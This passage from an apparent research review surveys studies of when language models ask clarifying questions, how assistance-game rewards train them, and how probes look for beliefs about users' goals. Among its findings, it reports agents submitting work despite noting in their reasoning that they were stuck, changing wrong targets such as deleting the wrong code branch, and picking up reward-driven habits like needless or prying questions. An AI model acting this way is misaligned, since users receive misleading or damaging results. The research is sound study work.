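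Rewarding the assistant with the user's rating also brings back the problem of bugs that the user never notices. The researchers told Gemini to base the assessments only on things a user could notice. This makes the simulated user more realistic, but an assistant trained on those ratings gets no extra reward for fixing such bugs.

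## Do language models ask questions when they are uncertain?

Most language models have never trained with a person, real or simulated, whose hidden goal determined their reward. They learn to predict text, and companies then train them further on people's ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. The questions they ask are therefore only indirect evidence of what models learn from assistance-game rewards. These questions still matter because developers would probably start with an existing language model when building a chat assistant to train on such a reward, and the reward could then strengthen the model's existing habits.

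### "What's 6?"

In an early example, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher a prompt containing ten short dialogues. In each one, a user asked a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown before giving the answer. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns.

Gopher was prompted to give the value of an expression once it had the values of all the variables. It did well when one or three variables were unknown, but it also asked a question when none were. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied "6".

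Gopher asked one question when there was one unknown, so it had not just learned to ask two. Its behaviour fits the rule "ask about whatever is unknown, but ask at least once". The ten dialogues in its prompt fitted both this rule and the intended one, because each had at least one unknown. Gopher picked up the habit from these dialogues with no change to its weights, so the result shows how a model extrapolates from ten examples, not what it would have learned from a reward.

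### Not knowing a fact and not knowing what the user means

The unknowns in an expression are easy to count, but most requests need some other measure of uncertainty. A common one is how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same request many times. However, they can vary for two reasons. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", which doesn't specify an adaptation. A model might alternate between two names because it interprets the question as being about different films, or because it settles on one film but doesn't reliably recall the actor. Asking the user would help in the first case, but in the second the model should look up the answer.

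Researchers can separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer by sampling interpretations before answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) has a model rewrite each question to remove any ambiguity, or state that it needs no clarification. *What Is a Clarification?* requires that a rewritten question have only one possible answer and keep the original meaning. For example, "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" is clear, but it does not clarify a question about the snake because it changes the meaning.

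The variation in answers then splits into two parts:

H(answer) = I(answer; interpretation) + H(answer | interpretation).

H is entropy, which is 0 bits if every sample is the same and 1 bit if the samples split evenly between two options. The first term on the right is the part that would disappear if the model knew which interpretation was correct, and the second is what would remain. Suppose that every split is even:

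| What the model has in mind | Entropy of interpretations | Entropy of answers | Part that asking the user would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two films, and it knows both actors | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One film, but it is torn between two actors | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two films with the same actor | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same film, although the user may mean another | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third case, the question is ambiguous but there is no need to ask. In the last case, the model seems certain because it does not account for the other film, so even an assistant that asked whenever it was uncertain would fail to ask. *CLAIM* (2026) notes that a model can give consistent answers to a request that lacks essential information. It therefore combines the entropy of the answers with a separate judgement about whether the request is complete.

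### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

A model can also recognize that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the same questions, the models nearly always did so without seeking clarification. The Claude models sought clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

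This gap does not prove that the models were wrong to answer, because they were prompted to answer and a wrong guess about a film does little harm. People often guess too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person told another what to build, and found that builders almost never asked about an ambiguous reference and usually acted on their best guess.

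When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, the models asked even fewer questions. They also became more likely to label clear questions as clear, but no better at recognizing ambiguous ones. This effect is harder to defend, because the passages might show which film is better known but can't show which one the user meant. Su and Cardie conclude that the models mainly treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. If so, background material is a cue that discourages deference, whereas a user's hedging might encourage it.

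Guessing does more harm in longer tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the first message was "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and the user gave the number of snowballs he needed and how fast he could make them only in later messages. All 15 models did worse than when they received the whole instruction at once, by 39% on average. Models kept about 95% of their performance when they got all the pieces in one message, so splitting the instructions had not removed any important information.

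The models often attempted an answer too early and then relied on it too much. In programming and mathematics, conversations in which the first attempt came in the first fifth averaged 30.9 points out of 100, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Part of this difference may reflect which tasks led models to answer early. Still, the opening question about Jay contains no numbers, so no belief about the user's intent could justify an answer. Waiting would have been enough, because the user was going to supply the rest without being asked, although nobody had told the models this.

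Later work found similar problems in newer models. For example, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative performance drops of up to roughly 30% in conversations where users revise their requests. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that could retrieve documents and found that at least one kept nearly all of its performance when the question was spread over several messages. *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed most of the performance gap through further training.

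### Needed questions missed, needless questions asked

A model can also be right to be uncertain and still ask a useless question. *QuestBench* (2025) gave models reasoning problems with a missing piece of information and scored whether they could identify the right question to ask. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly 91% of the time on one set of school mathematics problems, but only 50% on logic problems and 42% on planning problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched it in mathematics but scored 30% in logic and 8% in planning.

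*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in agents that write software and database queries. Its 300 tasks contain 1,131 deliberate gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplies the missing information only when asked about one of the gaps. To complete a task, the agent has to resolve every gap in it.

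| Model | Database gaps left unresolved | Needless database questions | Software gaps left unresolved | Needless software questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

In the table, a needless question is one that did not concern a deliberate gap, even if the agent was unsure about something else. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved far more database gaps than GPT-5.4 with the same share of needless questions, so it was better at finding the gaps, not just more likely to ask. On the software tasks, it missed most of the gaps and most of its questions were needless. It solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when the instructions were complete, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing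 information.

Claude's questions depended on what it found while working. When Trinh and colleagues let it read the database task and ask questions, but not inspect the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. This is evidence that Claude wasn't simply reacting to the wording of the request, but it could still have been reacting to other cues, such as a confusing column name.

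The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions without noticing that anything was missing, but Claude often did notice. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. An agent that doesn't notice the gap lacks the uncertainty that should make it defer, whereas one that notices and continues seems to have that uncertainty but does not act on it.

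In other tests, models had trouble judging when to ask and when to stop asking. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that programming agents struggled to distinguish complete instructions from incomplete ones, although talking to the user improved their performance on incomplete ones by up to 74%. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), models did poorly when simulated users refused to answer, because the models tended to keep asking for clarification. If a user will not answer, another question has little value, however uncertain the assistant is. Continuing to ask looks more like Gopher's habit than a calculation of what the answer would be worth.

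### Do agents ask more when the request is more ambiguous?

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) came closer to a controlled test. Ji, Zhang and colleagues built 69 tasks in which an agent maintains software systems, for example by deleting an old branch of a code repository. Each task has 32 versions with the same files, tools and correct action. The versions differ only in how clearly the instruction states the action, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether it places the action in a contained setting or one where a mistake would spread.

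The researchers tested three models in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it information and carries out its actions.

| Model | Harness | Runs in which the agent asked | Runs in which it changed a wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 44.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 38.3% | 15.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 31.8% | 24.3% |
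| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | OpenCode | 1.7% | 31.8% |

Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not nearly often enough. Among runs in which they acted, the share that changed a wrong target rose from 9.6% when the instruction named the target exactly to 75.1% when the instruction was vaguest.

Vagueness about the intended action had a less consistent effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked questions in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs across four levels of increasing vagueness. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about.

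The same agent asked questions in 42.0% of runs with contained consequences and 47.1% of runs with wider consequences, so higher stakes made little difference. However, stakes should matter only when the agent has some doubt, and these averages include instructions that named the target exactly. A fairer test would compare high and low stakes among the ambiguous instructions alone.

Even the result for uncertain targets has two possible explanations. The instructions with less certain targets used phrases like "the old one", which matched several objects. An agent could have asked because it found several matches, or because it had learned that such phrases often call for a question. Changing the files instead of the wording would help distinguish these explanations. If the instruction is always "delete the old branch", an agent that checks for matches should ask when there are three old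 branches and act when there is one.

### The same model asks more in some software

Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode on the same tasks. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) found an even greater dependence on the harness. It tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or a restriction was ambiguous or missing. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in an average of 26.6% of the incomplete versions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

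The models' uncertainty may still have influenced how often they asked questions. A harness can change the information a model has, and it can make asking easier, for instance by providing a dedicated tool for it. An assistant that weighs the drawbacks of asking should respond to both changes. The number of questions a model asks is therefore a poor measure of its uncertainty.

Agents also seem to have asked more often when the goal was missing than when a restriction was missing. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions. To estimate the value of asking, they replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version. When the goal was missing, this replacement raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%, so agents must have asked in at least 24% of those runs. When a restriction was missing, the rate rose only from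 0 to 3.2%. Agents with complete instructions succeeded 76.5% of the time, which suggests that agents asked about the task in only about 4% of the runs with a missing restriction (0.032 / 0.765).

These agents may not have been uncertain. If nobody mentions that a folder is off limits, the instructions look complete and nothing in them prompts a question. An assistant would ask only if its starting beliefs about what people usually want led it to expect unstated restrictions.

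Evidence from real use is more favourable but harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask at the wrong moments. Claude could also be responding to complexity rather than uncertainty, and longer tasks give it more chances to ask. When Claude stopped itself, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request only 13% of the time, and to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so these results do not show what models do without such training.

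### Comparing questions with the model's own uncertainty

All of these studies compare the models' questions with ambiguity as the researchers defined it. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) instead compares them with a measure of the model's own uncertainty. The models saw three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one, such as "Bottom left is bright pink", and had to say which grid the person meant.

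Each model first answered five times without the option of asking a question. Its confidence was measured as the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The model then received the same grids and description with an instruction to ask if it was uncertain. The results below are for about 480 descriptions.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions it asked about | 13% | 24% |
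| Confidence, all descriptions | 99% | 91% |
| Confidence, descriptions it asked about | 96% | 87% |
| Accuracy without asking, all descriptions | 91% | 77% |
| Accuracy without asking, descriptions it asked about | 71% | 78% |

GPT-5-mini asked questions on 6% of the descriptions when the grids were easy to tell apart and on 17% when they were more alike. Without asking, it would have got those descriptions wrong much more often than usual. Qwen asked at similar rates in both cases, and in this sample it would have been just as accurate as usual on the descriptions it asked about. On the full set of games, however, it tended to ask about harder ones. A smaller Qwen model almost never asked.

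Both models were slightly less confident about the descriptions they asked about, but confidence measured from five answers can take only a few values, so it is too coarse to show much. GPT-5-mini nearly always gave the same answer all five times, yet it asked about descriptions that it would often have got wrong. Something other than the measured spread in its answers must have influenced when it asked. This could have been uncertainty too slight for five samples to reveal, or a visible cue, such as similar colours, that usually goes with mistakes.

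Only 42% of Qwen's 116 questions were relevant to the task, and many of the others just asked which grid the person meant. When a researcher answered all 116, giving a clearer description if the question was irrelevant, Qwen's accuracy on those items fell slightly, from 77.6% to 74.1%. An assistant that asked in order to resolve its uncertainty should have asked about a specific difference between the grids and then used the answer.

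### Separating tone from ambiguity

No study yet seems to have changed only the tone of a request, kept its ambiguity fixed, and compared the resulting questions with the spread of the model's interpretations. Real conversations may well contain such cues. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) reports that the way people word requests for advice can identify those who most need a follow-up question. The office assistant would make a simple experiment:

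1. Give the model an address book with either one Sam or two, and word the request to send Sam a document either plainly or with a hedge. The address book determines whether the request is ambiguous, and the wording determines only its tone.
2. Tell the model to choose a recipient without asking. Repeat this many times for each of the four combinations and record how its choices vary. Shuffle the address book each time, because a model that always picks the first Sam would otherwise look certain.
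3. Allow it to ask, and record how often it does.
4. Compare plain and hedged requests for which the choices in the second step varied equally.

A hedge can be evidence that someone is missing from the address book, so the second step should also let the model choose "someone else". If hedging leads to more questions only when it also makes the model's choices more varied, the model is treating the hedge as evidence about the goal. If questions increase even when the choices don't become more varied, the model is probably reacting to the hedge itself.

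Another remaining explanation would be that a hesitant user may seem more willing to answer a question. The experimenters could control for this by stating in every request how disruptive an interruption would be for the user. They could then increase the stated disruption and see whether the model stops asking about hedged requests when there is only one Sam before it stops asking which of two Sams the user means.

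## What do language models learn when they are trained to ask?

Companies usually train chat models on ratings of single responses, where a rater reads a conversation and ranks several candidates for the assistant's next message. If one candidate is a question, the rater never sees the user's reply or the better answer that reply might have led to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters therefore prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that leaves the request unanswered.

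*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately supplies code that also removes common words, which the user had not requested. The other asks about the user's preferences. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. Both responses scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the code when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns and scored the outcome.

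### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang and colleagues rate a clarifying question by what happens after the user replies. They used factual questions with several accepted answers, often because people had understood them differently. Each accepted answer represents a simulated user who wants that answer.

1. The assistant produces six candidate questions and one direct answer.
2. For each candidate question, another model plays every user in turn and replies as that user would.
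3. The assistant then answers each user. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted.
4. A direct answer's score is the share of users who wanted that answer, and it wins any tie with a question.
5. Training makes the better response in each pair more probable.

Suppose half the users mean American football and half mean soccer. A correct answer about one sport scores 0.5, while a question that separates the two groups can score 1. This score is an average over hidden goals, like the return J in an assistance game.

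The researchers measured how well the assistant's answers matched the ones users wanted, on a scale of 0 to 100. A Llama 2 model that always asked a question scored 25.9 after learning from examples. Further training with a reward model built from single-response ratings raised this to 28.3, and training on later outcomes raised it to 32.8. With Llama 3, the three scores were 31.5, 30.9 and 36.5.

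Surprisingly, asking also helped when the original question was clear. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on these questions when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. One likely reason is that the simulated user knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. A real person looking for the answer usually can't give such hints.

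A version that could choose between asking and answering asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. By a rough calculation, it asked for clarification on 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the clear ones. It was better at identifying questions that were clear and that it would answer correctly (61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choices). Whether it asks therefore seems to depend more on whether it can answer correctly than on whether the question is ambiguous.

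### Questions that make a good answer more likely

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gives each simulated user a persona hidden from the assistant, such as a bistro owner in Brooklyn with a cat called Monet. The user makes an everyday request, and GPT-4, which sees the persona, writes a reference answer. The assistant, a version of Mistral 7B, then holds ten practice conversations with the user, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the reference answer most probable, train the assistant on it, and repeat the process with the updated assistant.

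After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant's answers to the original's in 72% of cases. When other language models played the user, the best results were 65% and 62%.

A random draw fixed the number of questions, so the assistant could not learn when to ask. In one variant, the researchers trained it on the questions but not the answers that followed, and it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Much of the full method's improvement came from learning to use the replies. When the original model wrote answers based on the trained assistant's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57%.

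The model answers may also have encouraged irrelevant questions. One of them advises an astrophysicist on a job interview and compares unexpected interview questions to mysterious letters she has been receiving. An assistant could earn reward by finding out about the letters, although they have nothing to do with the interview. An assistant that learned to pry in this way would not be misgeneralizing, because the flaw would be in the reward.

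### Rewarding the whole conversation

In CollabLLM, the hidden goal is a document to write, a program or a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini plays the user. To rate a response, the training program simulates several continuations of the conversation and averages their rewards:

reward = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity.

Length is the number of tokens in the conversation, λ sets the penalty per token, and interactivity is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. A trained version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, while the original model solved 12.5% when prompted to ask questions. Its interactivity score for document writing was 92 out of 100, up from 62. In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

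The interactivity term makes it harder to tell why the model asks questions, because a question can make a conversation more engaging even if the answer is useless. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. Such repetition would be useless to an assistant that was tracking what the user wanted, but it might benefit one that had learned to keep the conversation lively.

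### What a reward for the right answer teaches

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separated the effects of different rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions about financial reports, such as one that asks for an amount without giving the year. GPT-4o played the user and knew the intended question. The basic reward measured how closely the final answer matched the right one, and the researchers could add two others:

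- **Information gain** rewards a question if the user's reply makes the right answer more probable to a fixed copy of the model. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. The reward is 0.3 times this, or 0.33.
- **A label bonus** adds 0.3 if the model asks about a request that annotators labelled ambiguous. It subtracts 0.3 if the model fails to ask about such a request or asks about a clear one.

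| Reward | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |
| With information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| With label bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

The reward for the right answer alone is the closest to an assistance game's. It did not penalize questions, so the best policy would have been to ask whenever a reply could help. But the model asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests. Its training started from a version that never asked in tests, so it probably tried too few questions to learn that they help. Ortega and colleagues advise starting with nearly random actions, which addresses this problem. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, though the difference is large.

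The label bonus produced many more questions, but it also changed what the model was learning. A network can earn the bonus by predicting which requests annotators would call ambiguous, even if it isn't uncertain about the answer. For example, it might notice that a table covers two years and the request mentions neither. The bonus also led to more needless questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so the rates in the last row imply that roughly 60% of the model's questions were about clear requests.

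*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* had more success with a reward based only on the outcome, but it required the model to ask questions. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. A simulated user knew the full description and answered only what the assistant, Qwen3 8B, asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the missing details it included.

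With one question for each missing detail, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. Without questions, it recovered 13.6% after training and 14.8% before, so training had not just made it better at guessing.

When the assistant could decide when to stop asking questions, which it had never practised in training, it stopped too early. With a user who would answer everything, it asked an average of 1.9 fewer questions than there were missing details. Its questions also became more than 20 words longer. The limit applied to the number of questions, not their length, so the assistant had an incentive to ask about several things at once.

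Even so, the trained assistant helped real people in a study with 76 participants. It produced images closer to the target than the original model did, although people answered an average of only 2.8 questions instead of 4.9. They also finished sooner, in 440 seconds instead of 534.

### An assistance game for chat

The assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for language models, mentioned earlier, has no bonus for interactivity or for matching labels. Its parts are:

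| Part of the game | In a chat |
|---|---|
| State | All messages so far |
| Actions | The messages that the user and the assistant take turns to send until the user ends the chat |
| Reward parameters θ | A written task, drawn from a large collection, that the assistant cannot see |
| Human model | A language model that plays someone who wants the task done, perhaps with further training on real chats |
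| Reward | A second language model's judgement, based on the task description, of whether the assistant completed the task |

Suh and colleagues trained their assistants in almost exactly this way, although they were mainly interested in the gap between simulated and real users. Two other projects also fit the description closely.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training an assistant with a simulated user who has one interpretation of an ambiguous question in mind. The assistant can give one answer, give answers for several interpretations, or ask a clarifying question. Its reward is the accuracy of the final answer minus a penalty for each question and each word.

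Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a smaller game from conversations about shopping. A customer asks "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets are in view. The assistant earns 1 for identifying the right jacket, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. If two jackets remain, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then answering earns 0.9.

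| Method | Hidden goal | Main difference from an assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The answer the user wants | Allows only one question |
| Andukuri and colleagues | A persona | Fixes the number of questions at random |
| Wu and colleagues | A document, program or problem | Rewards interactivity |
| *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* | Missing details of an image | Does not let the assistant decide when to stop |
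| Li and colleagues | The intended question | Rewards agreement with ambiguity labels |
| Suh and colleagues | What the user intends | None of substance |
| Berant and colleagues | The intended interpretation | None of substance |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | The intended object | None of substance |

The last three are effectively assistance games, though they are not called that. Suh and colleagues did not focus on when their assistants asked questions, so the other two provide more evidence about deference.

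Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared several ways to train an assistant for their game. In one, the assistant learns to copy an ideal player. This method penalizes a needless question as much as a wrong answer, although the game deducts 0.1 for a needless question and 2 for a wrong answer. An assistant trained this way cannot adapt when the penalty for a question changes.

Their own method builds in the assistant's belief as a list of the objects that are still possible, which ordinary code keeps up to date. A language model drafts a question and an answer, and a small trained component chooses between them. This assistant asked the right number of questions more consistently than assistants that had to learn everything from the same reward.

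That result suggests that reward alone did not teach the other assistants to use the customer's replies as well. Whether an assistant asks at all is less informative in this game, because a clear request leaves only one object on its list of candidates. The rule "ask if the list has more than one" therefore always works for the first question. But to know when to stop, the assistant must keep track of what each reply has ruled out.

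### Do the questions follow ambiguity?

Wu and colleagues took an assistant trained on programming tasks and tested it on a different task, answering questions about a passage of text. The trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but also on 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%.

This could mean that the model had simply become more willing to ask. Signal detection theory provides a rough check. Suppose the model makes a noisy estimate of each question's ambiguity, with normal distributions of equal variance for clear and ambiguous questions, and asks for clarification when the estimate exceeds a threshold. If training had only lowered the threshold until the model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, it would also have done so on roughly 40% of the clear ones. The actual figure was 27.7%, which suggests that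 the model also got better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones.

GPT-4o, which had no such training, asked for clarification on 15.4% of the ambiguous questions and 4.4% of the clear ones. By the same calculation, it could still distinguish them about as well as the trained model, but it had a higher threshold for asking.

A low rate of clarifying questions can be misleading too. Li and colleagues tested their assistant on two sets of general-knowledge questions not seen in training. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other, which they interpret as restraint. But Zhang and colleagues report that annotators found about 56% of the questions in the second set, NQ Open, ambiguous. The assistant may have failed to recognize ambiguity outside financial reports.

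### Changing the price of a question

Berant and colleagues came closest to testing whether an assistant weighs the value of asking. They trained Gemma 2 9B with several penalties for asking and stated the current penalty in each prompt. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, so asking is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty. Suppose the assistant knows the answer to each interpretation and is 90% sure which one the user means. Asking would raise its expected accuracy from 90 to 100, so it should ask if the penalty is 2 but not if it is 20. If it is only 50% sure, it should ask in both cases.

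An assistant that guesses the right interpretation gets a higher reward than one that asks, so training it to copy the most successful conversations would encourage guessing. To avoid this, Berant and colleagues first find the sequence of actions that does best on average across all interpretations, then train the assistant only on conversations that follow that sequence.

On general-knowledge questions, the trained assistant asked in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 and 18% when it was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the penalties in a prompt but not trained on them, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, going from 34% to 22%.

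The trained assistant also adjusted smoothly to penalties for asking that it had not seen in training. That alone is weak evidence that its questions reflect uncertainty, because a network could learn a typical rate of asking for each penalty and interpolate between them. It would then ask less about every request as the penalty rose, including requests where a question was still worth asking.

A more demanding test measured the assistant's choices on individual questions about financial reports. When the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20, the assistant made 62% of the changes it should have made, and 58% of the changes it did make were correct. The untrained model made only 2% of the changes it should have made. Averaged over all penalties, the trained assistant asked about 42.9% of the ambiguous questions and 20.6% of the clear ones. In hindsight, it would have done best to ask about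 43.5% and 15.6%.

This is the best evidence so far that this kind of training can make a language model's questions depend on both ambiguity and the price of asking. The model may instead have learned a rule that combines the stated price with features of the wording. The test also covers only part of what a careful assistant needs. Lowering the prices of questions and words tenfold has the same effect on the best policy as making a correct answer ten times as valuable, but here the assistant could read the prices in its prompt. An assistant sending a confidential document would have to work out from the document how much harm a mistake could do.

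## Can a belief about another agent's goal be found inside a network?

Berant and colleagues trained an assistant whose behaviour did not show whether it had a belief about what the user meant or followed a rule based on price and wording. Researchers can try to find out which by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

### How a linear probe works

Take the office assistant that has to choose between two Sams. To look for a belief inside it with a linear probe, a researcher would:

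1. Run the trained assistant on thousands of requests and save the activations x of one layer just before it asks or acts.
2. Label each request with the Sam the user meant.
3. Train weights v and a constant b so that σ(v·x + b) predicts the label. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The assistant's own weights stay fixed.
4. Score the probe on requests it did not train on.

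A linear probe can succeed even if the network has not worked out the answer. When hints are independent, the log odds for accounting are a weighted sum of the hints, so a linear probe could compute a perfect Bayesian belief from an assistant that had only stored them. Researchers often take a linear probe's success as a sign that the network had already worked out the answer, because the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Training the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network helps to show when this inference is wrong. In work by Mikulik and colleagues, untrained networks were often about as readable as trained ones.

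Raw accuracy can mislead too. If 70% of documents go to accounting, a probe that always answers "accounting" is right 70% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) therefore reports (accuracy − m)/(1 − m), where m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. When m is 0.7, a probe with 85% accuracy scores 0.5.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a check against memorization. They trained a second probe on arbitrary labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them, and subtracted its accuracy from the real probe's to get what they called selectivity. If the real probe scores 95% and the second scores 90%, selectivity is only 5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such a low figure leaves it unclear whether the real probe relied on the property of interest or on something spurious.

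A probe can pass all these checks even if the network never uses the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and observe the network's behavior. They may push the activations along the probe's direction (steering) or replace them with activations saved from another episode (patching). If the assistant uses a belief about the two Sams, pushing the activations towards accounting should make it send more documents there, and a random push of the same size should not.

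A failed edit proves little, though. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that probes pick up some directions that predict a concept but hardly affect the output, and that removing those directions made steering much more effective. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often, and none had a consistent effect.

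### What would count as a belief over goals

An assistant has a belief over θ, in the sense that matters for deference, if it meets three conditions:

1. A probe can read a probability for each of several goals from its activations.
2. These probabilities change with evidence as Bayes' rule requires, whatever order the hints come in.
3. Altering the probabilities changes whether the assistant asks or acts. If asking is worth 0.8, raising the probability of accounting from 0.5 to 0.97 should make the assistant send the document to accounting without asking. Lowering it to 0.03 should make it send the document to sales.

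If an assistant had only an internal signal for hedging, turning that signal down might stop it from asking which Sam should get the document, but would not determine which Sam got it.

Researchers use the word "belief" for several things that a network might represent, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| What the network represents | Example from the office | Found so far? |
|---|---|---|
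| A belief about a fact | The address book probably lists two Sams | Yes |
| A model of what someone else believes | The user thinks there is only one Sam | Yes, in language models, but it is fragile |
| A distribution over what someone else wants | 60% accounting, 40% sales | Yes, in language models trained on users' flight preferences, but apparently not in any agent trained on reward alone |

### Beliefs about hidden states and facts

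The cleanest evidence comes from small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict sequences. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the next two digits are 1 and 0, Bayes' rule leaves two equally likely positions, one where the machine is about to print the fixed 0 and one where it is about to print the fixed 1. The chance that the next digit is 0 is still 1/2, but the observer's beliefs about the machine's position have changed. The observer now needs only one more digit to work out the exact position, which would not have been enough at the start. A network that discarded this difference would make worse predictions later.

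Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in transformers trained on slightly more complicated machines. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. For a machine with three hidden states, the researchers fitted a linear map from 64 of these numbers to the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. These probabilities form a fractal when plotted on a triangle. The map reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

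In a second machine, many different beliefs led to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore represented differences between beliefs that did not affect its next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues did not edit the activations, and they note that they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updating.

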